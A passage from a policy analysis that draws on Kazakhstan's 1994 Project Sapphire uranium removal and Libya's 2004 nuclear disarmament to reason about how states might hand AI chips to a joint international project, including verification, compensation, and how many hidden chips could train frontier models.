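Weber and Elwood Gift, an engineer from Oak Ridge in Tennessee, visited the plant in early March. They found an antique-looking padlock, one guard with a pistol, and steel buckets of uranium spaced out on plywood to prevent a chain reaction. They took samples from buckets picked at random.

*Analysis of HEU Samples from the Ulba Metallurgical Plant* (Gift, 1994) reported an average of 89.62 percent U-235, within 0.7 percentage points of what the plant had declared. The plant's analysts had tested four of the samples on the day, and their results matched even more closely. Kazakhstan had therefore described the enrichment of its uranium accurately. The quantity was harder to check. Weber says the visit verified it, but the samples held less than 15 grams of uranium in total, and the plant had more than 1,000 containers of mixed material.

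### Ten months of argument in Washington

The repackaging team did not arrive until ten months after Weber received the note. Kassenova reports that US officials first paused for a month, perhaps because they were occupied with Ukraine and North Korea. By the end of January 1994 the Pentagon official Jeffrey Starr had assembled a group from the defence, state and energy departments, the CIA and other agencies. *U.S. team assesses unsafe fuel from ex-Soviet country*, a Manassas Journal Messenger article based on interviews with participants, describes what followed.

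Starr's group soon rejected the cheapest option, better security at Ulba, because Kazakhstan's political future was uncertain. But the Department of Energy, which would have to store the uranium, opposed bringing it to America. According to Weber, the department mainly argued that buying the material would create a market for more. Other officials wanted Russia to take the uranium, to spare Washington the legal and financial trouble.

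Paying for the operation caused another dispute. Congress had created the Nunn-Lugar programme in 1991 to help former Soviet states secure and destroy their weapons. The programme did not specifically authorise buying nuclear material and shipping it to the United States, so using its money required long consultations with Pentagon lawyers. Environmental law also required a public assessment, but Starr's group withheld the uranium's amount and chemistry from it. The Department of Energy feared that a candidate in Tennessee's November elections would make an issue of the shipment. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary briefed the candidates in August, and none of them leaked the information.

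The agencies also disagreed about involving Russia. The State Department was trying to build closer ties with Moscow, but bringing in a third country would complicate the talks and might insult Kazakhstan, which wanted a bilateral deal. They decided to tell Russia without asking its permission. Vice President Al Gore wrote to Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin, and Nazarbayev telephoned President Boris Yeltsin, who promised not to interfere. During an earlier contact, a junior official at Minatom, Russia's atomic energy ministry, had asked for a share of the money, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports.

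President Bill Clinton authorised the mission on 7 October 1994. Laura Holgate, who worked on it at the Pentagon, later said the US government should be ashamed of how long it had taken. The uranium was still behind its padlock for most of that time. Courtney was more forgiving, since the United States had never done anything like this mission.

### Packing the uranium and flying it out

Three C-5 transport planes carried a 31-person team and its equipment to Ust-Kamenogorsk on 9 and 10 October. According to the declassified *Project Sapphire After Action Report*, the team began repackaging on 14 October and worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, until 11 November. It repacked the contents of 1,032 assorted containers into 448 shipping drums. The material included metal chunks, oxide pellets, contaminated graphite, and fuel rods in which the uranium was alloyed with beryllium, a toxic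 metal. To keep the operation secret, the Americans travelled to and from the plant in the dark. Time's *Arms Control* reports that their cover story was an IAEA inventory.

The government cooperated, but one employee at the plant did not. He repeatedly broke commitments, gave the team false information, and led two of its members into a building where a container of beryllium and uranium was on fire. The team had him removed from almost all further dealings with it. A team collecting an entrant's AI chips would also depend on local technicians, some of whom might be losing their life's work.

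The planners had wanted to leave on 1 November, before winter, but the presidential order came too late. Blizzards, mechanical faults and outdated forecasts then delayed the aircraft. The first C-5 left on 20 November with half of the uranium, and the rest followed the next day. The crews flew non-stop to Delaware, refuelling in mid-air, and transferred the drums to guarded trucks bound for the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge.

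Secretary of State Warren Christopher said at the press conference on 23 November that the IAEA would maintain safeguards on the material (US Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing*, 1994). The IAEA had first inspected Y-12 earlier that year. By October 1995 the plant had sent the last of the uranium to the company Babcock & Wilcox in Virginia, which diluted it into low-enriched fuel for power stations. The US Treasury was to receive the proceeds.

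### Why the quantities differ

| Amount | What it measures | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| About 2,200 kg | All the material, including beryllium and graphite | *Project Sapphire After Action Report* |
| About 600 kg | HEU, as a round number | US Department of Defense |
| 581 kg | HEU, as first declared | Nuclear Threat Initiative |
| About 526 kg | HEU after the shortfall reported in 1996 | Calculated from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's figures |
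| About 194 kg | The most that Minatom thought could have been there | Nuclear Threat Initiative |

Some of the confusion comes from mixing up the weight of the HEU with the weight of the U-235 in it. The *After Action Report* gives 600 kg as the weight of U-235, but at Gift's average enrichment, 581 kg of HEU would contain only about 521 kg of U-235.

In October 1996 the *Washington Times* reported that the blending had turned up 54.5 kg less HEU than the declared 581 kg. This does not support the political scientist William Potter's claim, in Transitions Online's *The Changing Nuclear Threat* in November 1995, that the team had removed more than the declared inventory. Potter may have relied on the higher, rounded figure of 600 kg. The Americans certainly removed far more than Minatom had on its books.

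The shortfall was 9.4 percent, enough for about two bombs at the usual estimate of 20 to 25 for the whole stock. The Department of Energy denied that anyone had stolen the material. It said both governments had known the quantities were imprecise and had chosen to secure the material before measuring it properly. Kazakhstan's ambassador also described the declared weight as an approximation for the Americans to verify. The gap is close to the 60 kg of other isotopes in 581 kg of HEU, so someone may have compared the weight of the uranium with the weight of its U-235, although the department gave a different explanation.

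An innocent mistake is more likely than deception, because Kazakhstan had volunteered the material, let the inspectors open whichever buckets they chose, and been right about the enrichment. But nobody could prove from the records that the mistake was innocent. Conway (1996), chairman of the US board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons plants, complained that the Department of Energy had drawn up a plan to test 130 of some 1,300 cans at Y-12 and never carried it out. By the time Babcock & Wilcox found the shortfall, the original containers were gone. Iran threatened to complain to the IAEA about suggestions that it had stolen the missing uranium.

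For an entrant handing over 100,000 chips, the same percentage error would be 9,400 chips, enough for a substantial hidden cluster. Such an error should be easier to avoid with chips because they have serial numbers and, unlike the uranium, are not mixed with beryllium. But an honest owner may still have lost track of broken or resold hardware. The two sides could agree in advance on how large a discrepancy they would treat as innocent, and count the chips together before moving them.

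### What Kazakhstan was paid

Kazakhstan asked the United States to keep the price secret. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites estimates of $10 million to $20 million in cash and goods, while the Kazakh ambassador put the total at $20 million to $30 million. Time, citing a Pentagon source, reported about $100 million, which may include wider disarmament aid. The Manassas Journal Messenger describes an undisclosed payment for the uranium at market value and a separate $20 million aid package, which would explain why other estimates disagree.

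The aid package partly expanded existing programmes, and one Kazakh official complained to Starr that the United States was offering what Kazakhstan already had. The goods delivered by August 1997 included 102 computers, 80 printers, 20 Nikon cameras, eight pursuit vehicles, four buses and medical supplies. Some of the aid went to medical facilities at Ulba and around Semipalatinsk, where Soviet nuclear tests had harmed people's health.

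Serious negotiations over the aid began only after the uranium had reached the United States. Starr took this as a clear sign of Kazakhstan's trust. Negotiating afterwards also left Kazakhstan with little leverage, and the last deliveries of aid arrived as late as 33 months after the flights. An entrant that gave up its chips before agreeing on the terms of admission would take a similar risk with a much more valuable asset.

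### The HEU that stayed behind

After the Sapphire material was removed, 2,900 kg of unused fuel for a reactor at Aktau, on the Caspian Sea, remained in Kazakhstan. This fuel was also HEU, enriched to 26 percent, and contained about 750 kg of U-235, more than the Sapphire material. Building a bomb from it would have been harder without further enrichment. When a reporter asked whether the Sapphire material was all there was in Kazakhstan, Defense Secretary William Perry replied that as far as he knew it was. That may have been true of weapons-grade uranium.

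In a project that began in 2001, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Kazakhstan's state nuclear company, Kazatomprom, moved this fuel to Ulba and blended it down. They split the cost of about $2 million, and the IAEA applied safeguards to the transport and the blending. The Aktau reactor's spent fuel contained three tons of plutonium, which workers eventually packed and moved to Semipalatinsk.

Kassenova reports that after Project Sapphire, Kazakh officials were ready to tell the Americans about problems such as the plutonium and poorly protected collections of dangerous pathogens. These later disclosures are better evidence of good faith than a 1994 claim to have handed over everything would have been. They also show how much dangerous material a state can still have after a large and sincere transfer.

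### Good intentions or a danger removed

The removal can still be read as a signal of good faith, even though Kazakhstan was paid for the uranium and did not need it. A Kazakhstan that secretly wanted nuclear weapons would have given up enough uranium for at least 20 of them, while an honest one lost almost nothing and no longer had to pay to guard the material. The payment also doesn't fully explain the decision, since a government interested only in money might have earned far more on the black market, though at enormous risk.

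US officials had less to learn from the removal itself, because Kazakhstan's parliament had already voted to join the NPT in December 1993. Suppose they were 90 percent sure that Kazakhstan was sincere, and thought sincere states were nine times as likely as deceptive ones to give up the uranium. The transfer would have raised their confidence to only about 99 percent.

Kazakhstan's disclosure in 1993 was probably more revealing. Weber recalls that US intelligence had no sign of HEU at the plant, and Moscow seems to have lost track of it, so a state planning a secret programme would have had good reason to stay quiet. The coming IAEA inspections weaken this argument somewhat, because they would soon have made the material harder to hide. An entrant could send a similar signal by declaring a data centre that the founding members had not found.

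Because the operation was secret until the announcement, Kazakhstan's neighbours and citizens could not see it as a signal of good faith, and the government could have backed out without public embarrassment. Both sides kept it secret to prevent theft. The danger was greatest once the team had packed the uranium, because anyone could then handle the drums safely.

The danger of theft was real. A Kazakh newspaper reported in 1996 that workers at Ulba, with help from guards, had stolen 100 kg of uranium in November 1995 and another 150 kg that December, after the HEU had been removed. The removal protected the HEU from thieves and foreign buyers whatever Nazarbayev's government intended. This seems to have been its main achievement, and it would have made the removal worthwhile even if nobody's opinion of Kazakhstan had changed.

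Kazakhstan's other disarmament steps made its intentions clearer. In May 1992, according to the National Security Archive (2014), Nazarbayev pledged to eliminate all nuclear weapons on Kazakh territory within seven years. Kazakhstan sent the more than 1,000 warheads it had inherited to Russia. This was a smaller sacrifice than the number suggests, because Kazakhstan had never had command and control of them, but it did fully control its nuclear material and facilities. In October 1995 it agreed to close the test tunnels at Degelen Mountain, which the US Department of Defense's *U.S.-Kazakstan Agreement to Seal Up World's Largest Nuclear Test Tunnel Complex* (1995) describes as the world's largest such complex. Bogue recalls that foreigners had been asking to rent the tunnels. Each of these steps removed an option that a deceptive state might have kept while selling its uranium.

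### How chips differ from the uranium

The uranium had been idle for more than a decade, whereas an entrant's chips would be earning money. On the estimates in the previous section, 100,000 H100-equivalents could bring in about $1.9 billion a year. An honest entrant would therefore sacrifice far more than Kazakhstan did. It might still convince fewer people, because chips are valuable to honest and deceptive states alike. Almost all of the uranium's value to a government lay in weapons, so only a deceptive government had much to lose by giving it up.

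Once the uranium was blended down, no later government of Kazakhstan could demand the weapons-grade material back, but the diluted uranium could still fuel power stations. Chips are harder to make safe this way, because hardware that runs a hospital's AI model can often help train a new one. Destroying the chips would give the founding members the same permanence, but it would waste billions of dollars of equipment. Returning them later would avoid that waste, but a deceptive state could wait to get them back, and the chips would age in the meantime. Under five-year straight-line depreciation, they would have lost 55 percent of their value in the 33 months between the Sapphire flights and August 1997.

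The Sapphire team also had only one plant to clear, and still needed four weeks to pack the uranium. An entrant's chips might be in a dozen data centres with different owners, and its companies might rent more abroad. The entrant could also replace what it gave up more easily. Ulba relied on Russia for enriched uranium, so Kazakhstan could not simply make more HEU, but an entrant with enough money could order another 100,000 chips unless the suppliers agreed to refuse.

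## Libya 2004: centrifuges shipped out, and what Libya got in return

Between January and March 2004, Libya let the United States and Britain remove a nuclear weapons programme it had worked on in secret for more than twenty years. Unlike Kazakhstan, which had sold leftover Soviet uranium it had no use for, Libya gave up equipment it had gone to great trouble to buy. The benefits it was to get in return, chiefly an end to sanctions and better relations with the West, would mostly come later. This makes Libya the closer precedent for an entrant that hands over its chips in the hope of admission. It is also a discouraging precedent, because seven years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi.

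### From secret talks to a public promise

By 2003 Libya had spent years under sanctions, mainly for its part in terrorist attacks such as the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people. It had also violated the NPT, which it had joined in 1975. From 1997 it bought centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the U-235, from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan.

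The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States* reports that Libyan intelligence officials first approached their British counterparts in early March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. They offered talks on eliminating Libya's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Flynt Leverett, a former White House official, later wrote that Washington explicitly offered to lift its sanctions if Libya dismantled the programmes and allowed verification. Only a handful of US officials knew about the talks, according to *Libya*, the record of a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in February 2004.

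Libya continued to buy parts while it negotiated. In early October 2003, US and British intelligence learned that the BBC China, a German-owned ship, was carrying centrifuge parts from the Persian Gulf to Libya. DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* (2004) reports that the owner agreed to divert the ship and a US Navy vessel escorted it to an Italian port, where investigators found several thousand components. That month Libya let US and British teams visit its weapons sites for the first time. They returned in December, and on 19 December Libya publicly renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles.

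The seizure makes Libya's good faith harder to judge, because a government that confesses after being caught reveals less about its intentions than one that volunteers. An unnamed US official said that Tripoli "saw how much we knew". Bush administration officials also credited the invasion of Iraq. Congressman Brad Sherman rejected that explanation in the House International Relations Committee's *Disarmament of Libya's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), arguing that Gaddafi had long wanted a way out of sanctions and that the seizure finally persuaded him.

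The dates support Sherman on the first point. Libya had offered to give up its chemical weapons in 1999, and it approached Britain in 2003 before the invasion of Iraq. But it opened its sites only after the seizure, and the parts on the ship suggest that until then it was still prepared either to continue its nuclear program or to give it up. An entrant still buying chips through front companies during its admission talks would raise the same suspicion.

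### What left Libya, and when

At a meeting in London on 8 January 2004, Libya, the United States and Britain agreed on a checklist of what to remove first. The most sensitive items were also the smallest. Libya handed over its nuclear weapon designs on 20 January, two days after the US and British teams arrived, and State Department staff flew the designs out on 22 January.

On the night of 25 January, a US Air Force C-17 landed at a former American base outside Tripoli. Tobey (2014) recounts in *A message from Tripoli, Part 4* that Americans, Britons and Libyans took almost five hours to load it with 17 pallets. The cargo was about 55,000 pounds (25 tonnes) of documents and equipment, including centrifuges and uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. It also included the guidance sets from five Scud-C missiles, and removing them made Libya's whole stock of those missiles unusable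 months before anyone could have destroyed it. A custodian short of time could similarly prevent large training runs at a data centre by first removing the equipment that links the chips together.

The rest went by sea in early March. Libyan drivers delivered only 10 of the 55 trailer loads in the first three days of an eight-day schedule. Don Mahley, who led the American team, complained to Libya's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa. Kusa had the roads between the depots and the docks closed to civilian traffic at night, and the loading finished on time.

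The White House put the ship's cargo at 500 tonnes, according to the Irish Times' *Libya gives up remaining nuclear-related equipment*, while Tobey gives 1,000 tons. The lower figure is probably right. Spencer Abraham, the US energy secretary, said the January airlift had carried about 5 percent of what the United States would eventually recover. The airlift carried 25 tonnes, which implies a total of about 500 tonnes.

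Libya also had HEU, which the Soviet Union had supplied for a research reactor at Tajoura, near Tripoli. On 8 March an aircraft took the unused fuel to Russia. According to the IAEA, the fuel was 80 percent enriched and contained about 13 kg of U-235, and the US Department of Energy paid the $700,000 removal cost. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2009 HEU shipment from Libya detailed* (2010) lists two later shipments, of 3 kg in 2006 and 5.2 kg in 2009.

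### Who would remove the equipment and who would verify it

When the first teams left for Libya, the IAEA and the US were still arguing about who was in charge. The IAEA insisted that its mandate gave it the lead on nuclear matters. US officials replied that Gaddafi's decision had come out of talks with the US and Britain, so US and British experts should identify and destroy the programme. The Southeast Missourian (2004) reports that the dispute worsened because the IAEA had said Libya was nowhere near producing a weapon, while the US and Britain thought it was further along than the agency realised.

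The IAEA, the United States and Britain agreed in Vienna on 19 January how to divide the work. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, announced that his agency would handle verification, while the United States and Britain would handle logistics, particularly moving sensitive items out of Libya. Diplomats expected the US and British teams to run their own investigations anyway, and one said the Americans did not want to be constrained.

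The IAEA sent two officials to oversee the transfer of the weapon designs. Both came from states that already had nuclear weapons, presumably so that nobody else would learn how to build one. The officials were present while US and British experts examined the documents, and sealed the documents before the flight. Two IAEA officials then watched the Americans break the seals in Washington. The agency also sealed some of the centrifuge equipment, which the Americans stored separately. This let a neutral body vouch for the chain of custody without having to transport the items itself.

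A joint AI project could divide the work the same way. The founding members probably have the technicians and the transport, but an entrant has more reason to accept a count from an agency that doesn't stand to gain the chips. The Vienna agreement, though, covered checking and moving the equipment but not what the United States could do with it afterwards, which later caused trouble.

### Why inspectors believed Libya

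The five hundred tonnes of equipment Libya handed over proved that it had given up a great deal, but it could still have kept some. Inspectors became more confident because they could compare Libya's account with other evidence.

Inspectors had wide access. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), ElBaradei's report of 28 May, lists 18 sites they visited in January and 11 in April, looking for weapons work. The April sites included two universities and part of a giant irrigation project that outsiders had long suspected of hiding something. Libya also handed over a computer hard drive and two disks with centrifuge drawings and manuals. At the Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, Richard Lugar, cited an official who said inspectors had learned as much about Libya's programmes in two weeks as about Iran's in two years.

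Suppliers provided an independent check on Libya's declarations. Libya declared that it had imported 1,587 tonnes of uranium in ore concentrate, in 6,367 containers, and the producers' documents confirmed the total. The IAEA similarly confirmed some of the centrifuge purchases with the supplier state. Chip makers' sales records could provide the same kind of check on an entrant's chip declaration.

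Libya also named its suppliers. The Congressional Research Service (2004), the US Congress's research office, reports that Libya's revelations about Khan's black market helped the IAEA's inspections in Iran. These disclosures may have been a more convincing signal than giving up the hardware. A government that surrendered only its centrifuges could have bought more later, but few smugglers would have sold them to a customer who had just exposed Khan's network.

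US intelligence agencies already knew much of what Libya disclosed. Paula DeSutter, who coordinated the removal at the State Department, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that their information had been "right on the mark", particularly about the nuclear programme, although the extent of some programmes had surprised them. Libya also knew, from the interception of centrifuge parts aboard the ship BBC China, that a false declaration might be detected. If founding members had no intelligence on the data centres of a country joining the arrangement, a declaration as full as Libya's would reassure them less.

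In March 2004 Libya had an unexpected chance to cheat when a container of parts for its more advanced centrifuges arrived. The authorities who seized the BBC China's cargo had missed the container. An expert quoted in a Reuters story carried by the Business Recorder said the parts had come from Turkey through Dubai. Libya reported the container to the IAEA and let it leave the country.

This was good, though not overwhelming, evidence of honesty. The parts were of little use without the centrifuges' rotating parts, which Libya had never received. Khan had confessed in February, so one of his associates might have revealed the shipment anyway. Still, a government that hoped to rebuild in secret had a reason to keep parts that nobody was looking for. An entrant could face a similar choice if chips it ordered before the handover arrived afterwards.

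Parts of Libya's account could not be proved. Libya said that it had never had any other weapon designs and had never acted on the ones it had. The IAEA called this "surprising", given how much effort Libya was putting into enrichment, and admitted that it was practically impossible to establish whether other designs existed. Drawings, like algorithms, are easy to copy. Some of the centrifuge parts that Libya had ordered were also missing. In the Arms Control Association's 2004 article *IAEA*, a US official suggested that the suppliers had cheated Libya, that someone had sent the parts back, or that a third party had them.

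DeSutter (2004), in *Completion of Verification Work in Libya*, told Congress on 22 September that the work was "essentially complete". This was too optimistic about chemical weapons. Tobey notes that after Gaddafi fell, the new government acknowledged chemical munitions that his had never declared. Nothing similar seems to have come to light about the nuclear programme. Founding members should therefore be careful about treating honesty in one area as proof of honesty in others. An entrant might disclose every chip in its civilian data centres but omit some that its army uses.

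### What Libya received

William Burns, the US diplomat who handled relations with Libya, told the Senate hearing that American policy would follow "Libyan action, not promises or an artificial time line", which in effect required Libya to act first.

| Date | What Libya gave up | What Libya received |
|---|---|---|
| January 2004 | Weapon designs and 25 tonnes of equipment and documents | – |
| February 2004 | – | An end to the US travel ban, and permission for US companies to negotiate their return |
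| March 2004 | About 500 tonnes of equipment, and the unused HEU fuel | – |
| April 2004 | – | Most trade with the United States |
| June 2004 | – | Direct diplomatic ties |
| September 2004 | – | An end to most remaining US sanctions |
| December 2005 | – | Low-enriched reactor fuel from Russia |
| May 2006 | – | Full diplomatic relations |
| July 2006 | 3 kg of HEU | – |
| December 2009 | 5.2 kg of HEU in spent fuel | – |

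If Leverett is right about the offer, the United States kept the main part of it fairly quickly. Most sanctions were gone six months after the ship sailed, and the September decision gave Libya access to $1.3 billion in frozen assets, according to Fox News. The IAEA's board found that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement but reported this to the UN Security Council "for information purposes only", and the council responded with praise. An entrant with undeclared chips would want assurance of similar leniency before it admitted to having them.

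RFE/RL's *Russia Delivers Low-Enriched Uranium To Libya* (2005) reports that Russia sent 14 kg of low-enriched uranium to replace the weapons-grade fuel it had removed. The Tajoura reactor could therefore keep running, with fuel that was much harder to misuse. But the replacement arrived 21 months after the original fuel had left. A gap that long would harm an entrant whose hospitals and companies were waiting for substitute computing power.

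Other rewards depended on more than disarmament. Burns said how quickly relations returned to normal would also reflect political reform, human rights and Libya's behaviour in its region. Libya stayed on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism after September 2004, so it still could not buy American arms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Libya* (2009), the decision to remove it from the list came in May 2006, more than two years after the last centrifuge parts had left the country.

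The Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* draws on interviews with Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, many of whom already regretted the deal. They felt cheated and humiliated, and the economic recovery they had expected hadn't come. They had also sought a guarantee of the regime's security and never received one. US and British negotiators had signalled that they would sell Libya military equipment, but nobody has established exactly what they promised or how the Libyans understood it. The promise on sanctions was the clearest, and the United States kept it better than the others.

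Libya had bargained more carefully over Lockerbie than over the centrifuges, which it gave up without tying each step to a reward. It paid the Lockerbie victims' families in instalments, each tied to a reward such as the lifting of sanctions, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The publicity annoyed Libya as well. The Americans had painted over the markings on the aircraft and the ship at Libya's request, but on 15 March they displayed the equipment at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where Abraham called the removal "a big, big victory" (*Remarks By United States Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham*, 2004). Libyan officials had not wanted to look as if they had acted out of fear, and they resented the speculation that followed.

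### The last uranium, held back in 2009

By late 2009, Libya's only remaining nuclear leverage was 5.2 kg of highly enriched uranium in spent reactor fuel, about a fifth of the amount needed for a bomb by the usual estimates. Libya halted the fuel's shipment without explanation on 20 November, just before a Russian aircraft was due to collect it, and the aircraft waited and then left empty.

The U.S. Embassy Tripoli's *Libya Halts Highly Enriched Uranium Fuel Transfer* (2009), a secret cable that later leaked, describes seven five-ton casks of the fuel in a facility where visiting American experts had seen one armed guard, whose gun may not have been loaded. The experts warned that within three months the fuel could get hot enough to crack the casks and release radioactive material.

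A week later Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam explained the delay to the American ambassador. The U.S. Embassy Tripoli's *Libyans Seek Renewed Commitment From U.S* (2009) records that Libya was "fed up" with the slow pace of relations and had not received the "compensation" it expected. Saif complained that Libya still couldn't buy American weapons, although it had richer natural resources than its larger neighbours and now had less to defend them with. Libya also had to pay to destroy its own chemical weapons, and the destruction plant alone would cost $25 million.

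The ambassador answered that Libya had caused many of the delays itself. Its officials had left a military sales agreement unsigned for months and held up visas for the Americans who were supposed to help with civilian nuclear projects. In August Saif al-Islam had given a hero's welcome to the man convicted of the Lockerbie bombing. Both accounts are plausible, and the broad promises of "cooperation" made it easy for each side to blame the other.

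The Moscow Times (2010) reports that Libya relented after Secretary of State Hillary Clinton telephoned its foreign minister, apparently to stress that Washington was committed to better relations. The uranium left on 21 December. Libya seems to have gained little more than this call by alarming two nuclear powers for a month.

Saif al-Islam had also asked what had become of the centrifuges. He called it a "big insult" to his father that they were in the United States and not under IAEA control. According to the U.S. Embassy Tripoli's *Final HEU Shipment Departs Libya* (2009), the Americans had destroyed any centrifuges they received and could not return them in their original form.

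The United States apparently ran some of Libya's centrifuges after receiving them. Lewis's *On Spinning Libyan Centrifuges* quotes the manager of the Oak Ridge plant, who said in 2005 that his staff were "setting them up and operating them" to learn how close other countries were to making bomb-grade material. Later press accounts, which conflict, say some of the equipment went to Britain or the Netherlands for tests. This did not necessarily break the deal, because Libya had given up the centrifuges for good. But a country that sent its AI chips into custody without agreeing on who might run, study or scrap them could expect similar treatment.

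### Whether a bomb programme would have saved Gaddafi

Libya fell into civil war in February 2011. On 17 March the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and NATO took command of the intervention six days later. By the end of October the rebels had won and Gaddafi was dead.

On 22 March, soon after the intervention began, North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament an "invasion tactic", in the translation quoted by PRI (2011). In a fuller version, quoted in Workers World's *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense*, the ministry accused the United States of coaxing Libya with words such as "guarantee of security". Libya had asked for such a guarantee but had not received one. 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011) predicted that anyone in Pyongyang who still favoured giving up nuclear weapons would now keep quiet. The intervention probably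 hardened North Korea's position but did not create it, because the country had already rejected the "Libya model" and tested a nuclear device in 2006, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out.

Those who think disarmament exposed Gaddafi can cite his own fears. His son Saif al-Islam told an interviewer whose work the Wilson Center published that one of his father's hardest considerations had been the risk that Western powers would later back an uprising, as they did in 2011. A bomb could not have prevented the uprising, but it might have made NATO hesitate to intervene. The Marine Corps University's *Libya's Nuclear Disarmament* (2012) found that many observers had concluded from Libya's case that states without nuclear weapons are more likely to suffer intervention.

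The case against this view is that Libya had no bomb and was not close to one. In December 2003 it had no working enrichment plant. It had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges but had received only two complete ones and many parts for the rest, none of them rotating parts. According to the Wilson Center's account, Libya's initiatives collapsed one after another, largely because the state was too weak to run them. Ploughshares Fund's *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet* adds that removing the nuclear program made the war less dangerous for everyone else, because nobody had to worry about nuclear material in the chaos.

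How much protection Gaddafi gave up depends on how fast the programme would have moved. Saif al-Islam and the programme's last director both estimated that Libya had been five years from the nuclear threshold. On that estimate, it would have reached the threshold by the end of 2008, more than two years before the uprising. The Wilson Center's account calls the estimate clearly unrealistic, and the estimate also assumes that the United States would have left the programme alone after finding it. Gaddafi probably gave up very little protection, but he did give up most of what he could bargain with, which helps explain why his government tried so hard to use 5.2 kg of spent fuel as leverage.

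Giving up the programme was also a weaker signal to outsiders who knew how badly it was going. But if senior Libyans believed they were five years from a bomb, they thought they were making a large sacrifice. An entrant's leaders could likewise overestimate their national AI programme and expect more gratitude for giving it up than the founding members think they owe.

### What an entrant risks by going first

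Libya could not undo its part of the deal once its centrifuges had been shipped out, but the United States could still delay or withhold what it had promised in return. An entrant that surrendered all its chips before admission would be in the same position, and delay would cost it more because Libya's centrifuges were earning nothing. On the five-year depreciation schedule used earlier, $3.1 billion of chips would lose about $310 million in value over six months, which is how long Libya waited for most of its sanctions relief. They would lose about $1.3 billion over the 26 months it waited for full diplomatic relations. If nobody could use the chips in the meantime, the entrant would also miss about $4 billion in revenue.

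The founding members also have reason to avoid a bargain that leaves the entrant without leverage. Libya's only remaining way to protest was to break a commitment, which made it look as if it were going back on disarmament as a whole. Rules that leave the entrant some leverage would let it press a complaint without appearing to cheat. Later candidates will also notice how the project treated the first one, and if the founding members save a little by paying late, the next state may refuse to hand over its chips.

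The terms of the exchange matter as much as the timing. Libya did best with specific promises, such as sanctions relief, and worst with vague ones, such as military cooperation. A country joining the arrangement might seek a vote on the joint board by a certain date, or a fixed amount of computing time from the day its chips leave. It should also ask the founding members to write down which conditions they may not add later, since Libya's relations with the United States came to depend on its human rights record and on how it received a convicted bomber.

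Written terms about centrifuges would not have saved Gaddafi, because NATO intervened over his treatment of the uprising. An entrant that fears for its government's survival would need a separate security guarantee, and might doubt it even if it got one. The founding members can more credibly offer things they cannot take back. If the entrant receives some of the project's research as each group of chips leaves, it will still have that research if relations break down. The founding members would be taking a risk, because a dishonest entrant would keep the research too.

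## Chips that stay outside custody

An entrant can do little with the research it takes home from the joint project if it has no chips. The founding members should therefore care more about how much compute the entrant keeps than about how much it hands over. Suppose one state hands over 100,000 of its 110,000 H100-equivalents and keeps 10,000, while another hands over 19,500 of its 20,000 and keeps 500. The first state has given up about five times as much as the second, but it has kept twenty times as much and is the more dangerous member if it means to cheat.

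Residual compute includes chips the entrant hid before the transfer and chips it buys or makes afterwards. The entrant could also rent chips abroad, which would leave no hardware on its territory for inspectors to find.

### How few chips would matter

A hidden stock of chips is dangerous if it can train a powerful model before anyone finds it. The length of a training run is

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

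where utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. With 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days.

An entrant handing over 100,000 chips could mislay almost this many by accident if its records were no better than Kazakhstan's uranium inventory.

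| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 50,000 | 14 hours | 6 days | 58 days |

These times could be shorter. The 290 days would fall to about 117 with the faster arithmetic and higher utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume.

Hidden chips are a concern for the founding members because some frontier models need fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that the company had used fewer than that for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A state with 10,000 hidden chips could therefore have trained most of those models in under ten months each, if it had known how.

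A lack of know-how is a real obstacle for a secret team. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's disclosure of its training compute, quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. A secret team working alone would probably need more operations to get the same result, but one in a member state might not, because the joint project would be teaching its members its best methods.

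The disclosure also covers most of the models, but not all. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have needed more than 10²⁶ operations. In Nesov's example, Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which would keep 10,000 chips busy for about 870 days. But Nesov thinks newer methods have made training about three times as efficient. If so, the same chips could now match Fable 5.0 in 290 days.

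McCandlish concluded that 10²⁶ is too high a threshold for regulators. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026, and 10,000 hidden chips could finish a run of that size in a month.

### Why the dangerous number falls each year

About 7,900 H100-equivalents at 40 percent utilisation can finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in a year. If better algorithms reduce the operations needed for the same capability each year, the number of chips needed falls at the same rate. With the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, fewer than 300 would be enough after three years.

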